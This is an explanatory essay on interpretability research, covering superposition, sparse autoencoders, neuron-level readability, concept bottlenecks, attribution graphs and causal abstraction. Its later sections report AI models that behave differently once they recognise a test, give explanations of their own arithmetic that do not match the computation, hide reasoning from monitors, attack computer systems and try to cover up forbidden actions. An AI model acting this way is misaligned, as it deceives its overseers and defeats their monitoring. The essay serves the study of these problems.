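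The main limitation of a concept activation vector is that it can only test a concept somebody has already thought of. In the loan example, nobody would have tested the classifier for sensitivity to capital letters unless they already suspected it.

### Superposition

The obvious way to find concepts nobody has thought of is to look at the neurons one by one, which works for some neurons. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, have several apparently unrelated meanings. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

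The leading explanation has been superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built toy models of it in 2022. Take 100 features and a layer with 20 dimensions. The input x is a list of 100 numbers, one per feature, and the network has to squeeze them into 20 numbers and then recover the original list:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

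W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction in the 20-dimensional layer. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible, with errors on more important features counting more.

Suppose a network has 20 dimensions to represent 100 features. If most features are active most of the time, the network does best to keep the 20 most important and drop the other 80. If each feature is rarely active, it does better to give directions to many more than 20 and let them overlap. If all 100 get directions, at least one pair must have an overlap of about 0.2 or more, measured as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them.

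In a simple example, three features, A, B and C, overlap by 0.2. Training has stretched their vectors so that each has a dot product of 1.25 with itself and 0.25 with each of the other two, and has set their offsets to −0.25. If only A is active, with a value of 1, the network correctly recovers 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 for A and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for B and C. If A and B are both active with a value of 1, the network recovers 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25 for C, although C was absent from the input. This false signal is called interference, and some researchers suspect it is also a cause of adversarial examples.

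Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the 100 features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 74% of inputs have at most one active feature. The ReLU also matters because it removes the slightly negative values that the offsets produce. Without it, the network keeps only the top 20 features.

Superposition would leave neurons with mixed meanings. Each feature's direction has to involve at least one of the 20 units, so if all 100 features are stored, the average unit helps represent at least five. The inputs that activate a single unit would then be of several unrelated kinds. The toy model shows that superposition can help a network that has more features to represent than units. Whether large networks also use superposition has to be tested empirically, and the question became contentious in 2026.

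### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, a researcher needs some way to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector a, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The list f says how active each feature is. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and â is the attempt to rebuild a from those directions. The two b terms are offsets. Training minimises

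‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features or strongly active ones. λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_dec must have a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty just by lengthening them and shrinking the activations.

To see what the penalty does, suppose a layer has two units, its activation vector is (3, 4), and the offsets are zero. A dictionary with one direction for each unit needs activations of 3 and 4 to rebuild the vector, so the penalty is 7λ. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only a single activation of 5, so the penalty is 5λ. If this combination is common in the data, training will tend to give it its own direction in the dictionary.

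Researchers don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should find. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a very small language model with 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Some features responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences. A person rated how interpretable features and neurons were, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it was for. A year later, Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and one of those features was the Golden Gate Bridge direction.

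### Labelling the features

An autoencoder doesn't label its features. A person can label one by reading the texts that activate it most and writing down what they have in common, but 34 million features are too many to label by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 read excerpts of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other excerpts. The description's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations. Researchers later applied the same procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders.

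This is a fair test, because a description that merely sounds right will produce bad guesses. But it checks only what makes a feature active, not what the feature then does to the output. Researchers also usually show the labelling model the strongest examples, so its labels tend to fit those and miss the weaker ones, which are far more common.

### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

The dictionaries don't include every concept a model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Failing to find a feature for deception, for example, would therefore be weak evidence that a model doesn't represent deception.

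Features also split as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary may have one feature for a certain kind of computer code where a larger one has three, and no size is obviously correct. David Chanin and colleagues described a worse version of the problem in 2024, in which a feature seems to mean "starts with the letter S" but does not activate on particular words, such as "short". The sparsity penalty encourages this because it favors fewer active features. With separate features for the first letter and the word, every "short" activates two. If the feature for "short" also encodes the first letter, only one needs to activate. The label "starts with S" then looks right on nearly every example a person checks, but it has exceptions that nobody would predict.

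The part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when the autoencoder's version replaces its activations at one layer. The model usually dropped to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that papers often obscured this by reporting the change in loss on a scale that makes it look small.

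The most influential criticism came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on the method. In March 2025, the team reported on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new kinds of request. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse on these requests, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded information useful for the task. The team then gave this line of research lower priority.

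The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the concept it had to find. A probe is generally the better choice when labels are available, but an autoencoder still makes sense for someone who doesn't know what to look for. Researchers are still working on the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called it a valuable tool and presented a new variant in June. But the features an autoencoder finds are best treated as suggestions to check, and its dictionary of features as an incomplete list of the network's concepts.

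### The return to single neurons

The second network, the autoencoder, may be unnecessary. It is used on the assumption that the neurons themselves are unreadable, which looked doubtful by early 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a language model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much bolder case. Cammarata had helped convince the field that neurons were tangled, and now argued that the original evidence had been a mistake. On the new reading, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. InceptionV1's last layer did look like a jumble, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with design improvements that later became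 standard, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% made no sense yet.

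The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy" during training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata considers this a normal expansion to related concepts. That may be right, but people who look for a connection after the fact can find one between almost any two things. The retrained image classifier seems to me better evidence than the 90% figure, because changing the supposed cause of the mess made the mess go away.

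The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp replies, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also objected that it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

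In November, Cammarata's group at the company Goodfire responded to the charge of guesswork with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. From a description alone, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The language model could also write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

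These tests are much better than asking whether a description sounds right, but the 95% comes from telling activating passages apart from random text. Telling a passage about the *Titanic* from one about another shipwreck would be harder. The 2.9% may also make the method look better than it is because, as Bushnaq argued about autoencoders, a small rise in loss can mean a large loss of ability.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the silencing test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neat behaviour came from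 the router, which sorts similar tokens together before any neuron sees them. None of this shows that the neurons are unreadable, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% figure directly. It does mean that a person could understand every neuron and still be unable to follow what produced one word.

A neuron in a language model multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds, whereas most earlier work looked at what activates it. They described the added vector in words using the J-lens, a technique that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace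 in Language Models*.

Their best example is a neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. It is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Its inputs alone make it look like a mix of unrelated concepts, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of them.

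The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things, and one doesn't confirm the other. A neuron could add a single clear concept each time it activates, even if no short description covers the situations that activate it. The J-lens also looks for things a model could put into words, so it may be a poor guide to contributions that words can't express. Knowledge is still spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, although most of the changed neurons represented something related to the fact.

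In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how both camps could be partly right. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is most needed, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. The toy model's 20-dimensional layer is more like a residual stream than a layer of neurons, since nothing nonlinear happens inside it. If Linsefors is right, sparse autoencoders may still be worth using on the stream even if they aren't needed for the neurons.

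Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a trained classifier, much as autoencoder features had in Google DeepMind's test. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they are already part of the network, so they need no separate training. All these results are from open models, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on closed models with unpublished designs.

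Even a perfect list of concepts would not show how they combine. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved much of its effort to problems that matter for safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

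### Building the concepts in

Designers can avoid the search by deciding in advance which concepts a network must use. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues studied in 2020, one network looks at the input and scores a fixed list of named concepts, and a second network sees only those scores:

c = g(x), then y = f(c).

To identify a bird, g might score "red wings" and "hooked beak", and f would choose the species from the scores. A person can read and correct these scores. If the model has missed the hooked beak, they can change that score and get a new answer.

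People have to label the concepts in the training data, which is expensive, and restricting the model to those concepts can reduce its accuracy. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes to distinguish 200 species of bird. An ordinary network got about 17.5% of the pictures wrong. The bottleneck model got about 24% wrong when they trained its two parts separately, and about 20% when they trained them together. But on X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on whether the listed concepts capture the information the task requires. Doctors already grade knees by a short list of signs, whereas 112 attributes may not be enough to distinguish two similar species of sparrow.

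The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose two species both have red wings, and g gives one of them a score of 0.71 for that concept and the other 0.74. A reader would take both scores to mean that the wings are probably red, but f can learn to tell the species apart by the second decimal place. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this problem, called leakage, with handwritten digits in 2021. They trained a network to score only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then used the scores to classify other digits as odd or even. The predictions were well above chance, although the scores should have been useless for this task.

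Rounding each score to 0 or 1 prevents most of this leakage but usually lowers accuracy further. Training both parts together makes leakage more likely, because g is then trained to output anything that helps f. So the improvement from 24% to 20% on the birds may be partly due to information that people reading the concepts wouldn't see. Also in 2021, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to examine what jointly trained models relied on for each concept. They found that it often didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the picture, so a score called "hooked beak" may have little to do with the beak.

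Language models make the problem harder because no list of concepts covers everything people write about. In 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues built concept bottlenecks into language models. These models classified text about as accurately as ordinary ones. The named concepts weren't enough for generating text, so the researchers added unnamed units. They trained a classifier to detect the named concepts in the unnamed units, and trained those units to prevent detection, so that the named concepts would still control what the model wrote about those subjects.

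Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies the idea to a model with 8 billion weights. It has about 33,000 concepts that people chose, about 100,000 more that it learned in training, and a separate path for whatever neither set captures. Guide Labs reported that the model has about 90% of the capability of comparable models, and that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes through the concepts. But that 84% includes the learned concepts, which have no names, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, so people still have to work out what they mean.

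## Tracing the steps between concepts

A list of the concepts active in a model doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. Suppose a language model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and researchers find features for Dallas, Texas and capital cities active at the same time. The model may have worked out the state first and then its capital. Or it may have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", in which case the Texas feature had no effect on the answer. To find out, researchers have to trace which features influenced which.

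Researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a step of the computation. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit more strictly as the smallest part of a model's computation that performs a specific task.

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method of drafting a circuit for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how the method works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are mostly features and whose arrows show how much each node contributed to the next.

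### Building an attribution graph

A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues start by training a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but an autoencoder only rewrites a set of activations, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a block of neurons and predicts what comes out. Its features can therefore stand in for the calculation itself. At layer ℓ it computes

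a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to and including ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream as it enters the block, a_ℓ lists how active each feature is, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the neurons. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second line lets a feature at layer 3 contribute directly to the output of layer 3 and every later layer, so the graph doesn't have to show the same feature repeatedly. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

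A model that runs on this substitute alone is a poor copy. In an 18-layer test model, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, although the test left out the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They calculate the error at every layer,

e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ,

where y_ℓ is what the real neurons produced, and add it back in. They also copy the original model's attention patterns (how strongly each word draws on each earlier one) and hold them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. It would do so however bad the features were, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The errors appear in the graph as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and nobody can interpret them.

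Fixing the errors and the attention patterns makes the arrows easy to calculate. The total input to a feature t is now a plain sum over the active nodes s that come before it:

h_t = Σ a_s · w_s→t

Each term represents one arrow and equals the earlier node's activation times the weight connecting the two nodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from Texas features, 1.2 from features for naming a capital, 0.6 directly from Dallas features, 0.4 from error nodes and −0.2 from something else. Its total input is 4.0, half of which comes from the Texas features.

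Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The program ignores the signs and rescales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. In the example, the arrows into "Austin" have a combined size of 4.4, so Texas has a direct influence of 2.0/4.4, or 0.45, and Dallas one of 0.14. If Dallas supplies 80% of the input to Texas, the path through Texas adds 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, which gives Dallas a total influence of 0.50. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the answer and discards the rest.

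Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to several sizes. Its completeness score, which would be 1 if features accounted for everything and errors for nothing, was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A person then reads the remaining features, labels them and groups those that play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods covered all the cases. A published diagram with six or seven boxes therefore depends on many human decisions.

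### From Dallas to Austin in two steps

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A person would probably work it out the same way. The graph also has a route from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use a memorised association as well.

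All this describes the copy, which might work differently from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the original by pushing groups of features below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features stayed active, but the model no longer answered with a capital.

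They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features instead, the model output "Sacramento". This suggests that the Texas features helped produce the original answer, since replacing a by-product should have made no difference. Swapping in features for places that aren't US states also worked, though some had to be activated more strongly.

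The steps in other graphs also resemble human reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked Haiku what other symptom to ask about. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt never named it, and they promoted "visual disturbances", one of its warning signs. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. In another medical case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether it had compared the possible diagnoses.

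Haiku can also prepare for a word well before writing it. When the model was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break altered the ending, while changing them at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

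### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of whether a readable graph matches the method a person would use, because almost everyone learned the same method at school. To add 36 and 59, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for adding such a pair, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

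The feature for the pair of last digits works like an entry in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for the network to have such a step. Before its threshold, a feature's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, so if f(x, y) is its response to a pair of numbers,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

Suppose a single feature detected "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers by adding a contribution from each. It would have to exceed its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The incorrect pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also exceed the threshold. The network therefore needs an intermediate layer of features that recognise particular combinations of numbers.

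The same table entry is also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features at each stage. Suppressing either number's last digit shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. That is hard to reconcile with the school method, in which the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column. Other results are less clear. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit, but anybody who misread 36 as 39 and carried correctly would also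 get 98. With the 9 suppressed, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features in the graph as before, so the question hadn't prompted the model to switch to the school method.

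The reply is plausible but not faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this, because the school method is valid and gives the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, but it learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Nothing in training required the two to agree. The graph is incomplete and may miss some carrying that the model also does, but the experiments show that the answer depends heavily on steps missing from the model's explanation.

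The real method is similar to what people do when they estimate a bill and then check the last digit. A person could understand either the method or the model's account of it. The two differ because of how the model describes itself.

Researchers also disagree about how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers along a helix and manipulate it with a "Clock" algorithm to add. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show much the same method at different levels of precision, but some features, such as those for sums that begin with certain digits, don't fit the trigonometric description. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose something closer to carrying. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to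 anticipate a carry from the right, and they find that models look only one digit ahead. This works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for several, when the carries get more complicated. The studies used different models, so they could all be right. The same model can also look different depending on whether researchers describe it in terms of features, geometry or digits.

### Causal abstraction

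A more direct way to settle such questions is to write down the human algorithm first and test whether the network follows it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a formal version of this test in 2021. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and changing that part affects the network's answer in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's.

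The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations in the part they want to test. They then run it on a second input, the base, but replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. The algorithm predicts what the network should output.

Suppose the base is 36 + 59, which has a carry of 1, and the source is 21 + 32, which has a carry of 0. If some part of the network stores the carry, copying its contents from the source to the base should produce 3 + 5 + 0 in the tens column and leave the 5 in the ones column unchanged, so the network should answer 85. A different answer would suggest that the part has a different role.

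| What the swapped part stores | Predicted answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| The carry | 85 |
| The rough size of the sum | 55 |
| The last digit of the sum | 93 |
| The whole answer | 53 |
| Nothing the network uses | 95 |

The choice of source matters. With 31 + 52, which also has no carry, the rough size would be about 83. Combined with a last digit of 5, that would give 85, the same as a swapped carry. Researchers therefore use many pairs and calculate

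accuracy = (swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps tried).

An accuracy near 1 on varied pairs would be strong evidence for carrying, and much stronger than the model's own word for it.

The part can be a direction in a layer's activations instead of a neuron. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced a version of the method that searches for such directions. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others used it that year on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, asking the model whether a price lay between two limits. The network closely matched the algorithm most people would use, with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and the other for whether it was below the upper one.

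### When any algorithm fits

One problem with saying that parts of a network "correspond" to variables is that somebody has to choose which part stands for which variable. Hilary Putnam raised the same problem for physical objects in the 1980s. He argued that an ordinary object such as a rock passes through enough states to count as running any simple program, if one is free to decide what each state means. Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system really implements a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in situations that didn't happen. An interchange intervention creates such a situation, so it might seem to answer Putnam's argument.

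In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that matching a network to an algorithm doesn't establish that the network uses that algorithm if the mapping between them is free enough. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently powerful mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", yet the mapping matched them to an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy.

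The addition example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer stores the four digits of 36 and 59 but calculates nothing. A very flexible mapping can compute the carry from these digits itself. If a researcher uses the mapping to change the carry to 0, it can replace the stored digits with those of two numbers that add up to 85. The rest of the network then outputs 85, as the algorithm predicts, even if the network adds by an entirely different method. A powerful probe can similarly learn a task by itself.

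Researchers usually respond by restricting the mapping. Geiger's 2023 method allows only a rotation of the activations, so a variable has to lie along fixed directions and the mapping can't add digits itself. Researchers can also fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on inputs of a different kind, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score isn't evidence of what training produced.

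This reply works, but a network could store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate, and a restricted test would miss it. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much freedom the mapping had. Some restriction is clearly necessary, since few people would accept that a random network identifies the recipient of a drink, but nobody has shown exactly how strict it should be.

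### How often tracing works

The published attribution graphs are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Most failures have known causes. One is that the graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph mostly traced the answer to a feature for text that comes after "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark the correct option. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended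 the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity is sometimes the explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. These features make the model decline to say what sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays. They are inactive for Michael Jordan, so an ordinary graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

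Error nodes cause the most trouble on strange inputs. One prompt asked for password-stealing software with garbled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness when explaining adversarial inputs, because attackers look for inputs unlike those a transcoder was trained on.

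Even a clear graph may describe the wrong mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues removed single features from the real model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. The copy and the original responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, but the differences grew over further layers. Many of the experiments that supported the graphs changed whole groups of features at once, and the researchers usually chose the layer where the effect was largest. Labels can be wrong too, even in arithmetic. The team first took the table entry for 6 and 9 to mean that the sum ends in 5, based only on examples of text.

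Other groups have tried the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws the graphs for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a more independent check. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and used it to study a task that Michael Hanna and colleagues had already partly explained. The model is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to continue with a later year. Hanna's team had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

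The transcoder chose the same token as the model 59% of the time, in line with Anthropic's results, and many of its features made sense. Several were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence, and one responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But the most influential feature for one of the likely answers promoted high numbers whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another worked only for starting years from 6 to 14. The neurons Hanna's team described adjusted to the starting year much more generally. This may be partly because Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while Hanna's team used many. The replication therefore supports the claim that the method finds readable features, but gives weaker support to the claim that it recovers how the network itself divides the computation.

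### The retreat from complete reverse engineering

Using these methods to trace how a model computes one sum takes a dictionary of millions of features and a lot of human attention, and the result is still partial. By the end of 2025, one of the leading teams had moved from full reverse engineering to problems whose solutions it could test on current models. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

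The researchers were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. The errors in learned dictionaries persisted. When a researcher ablates one part of a network, other parts tend to compensate, which is called self-repair and can make an important part look unimportant. Most existing techniques also work poorly on what matters in current models, which write long chains of reasoning and act over many steps.

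Their favourite example of the alternative is an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become good at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to understand how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

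Nanda and colleagues call complete reverse engineering one bet among several and concede that it might succeed with more time and investment. But they want to judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks, and they think most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

The Anthropic team that developed the graphs explained its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey attributes the change more to urgency than to disappointment. Developers have relied on reading what models write, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led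 a model to act as it did, and they can't wait for a complete theory. The team still does basic research, but it now also looks for descriptions at levels other than that of individual components.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives the best-known defence of the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which expresses a personal view. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. Two explanations of a model's behaviour may predict the same outputs, for instance when a model might be scheming, and researchers can tell them apart only by examining the model's mechanism. Gao also expects understanding to carry over better to future models, because a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning.

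Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, which a person can understand in a day. However, the team trained new models with very few connections to make this possible, so the simpler circuits don't show that existing models have become easier to explain. Gao acknowledges that every technique still scores zero on the strictest available measures.

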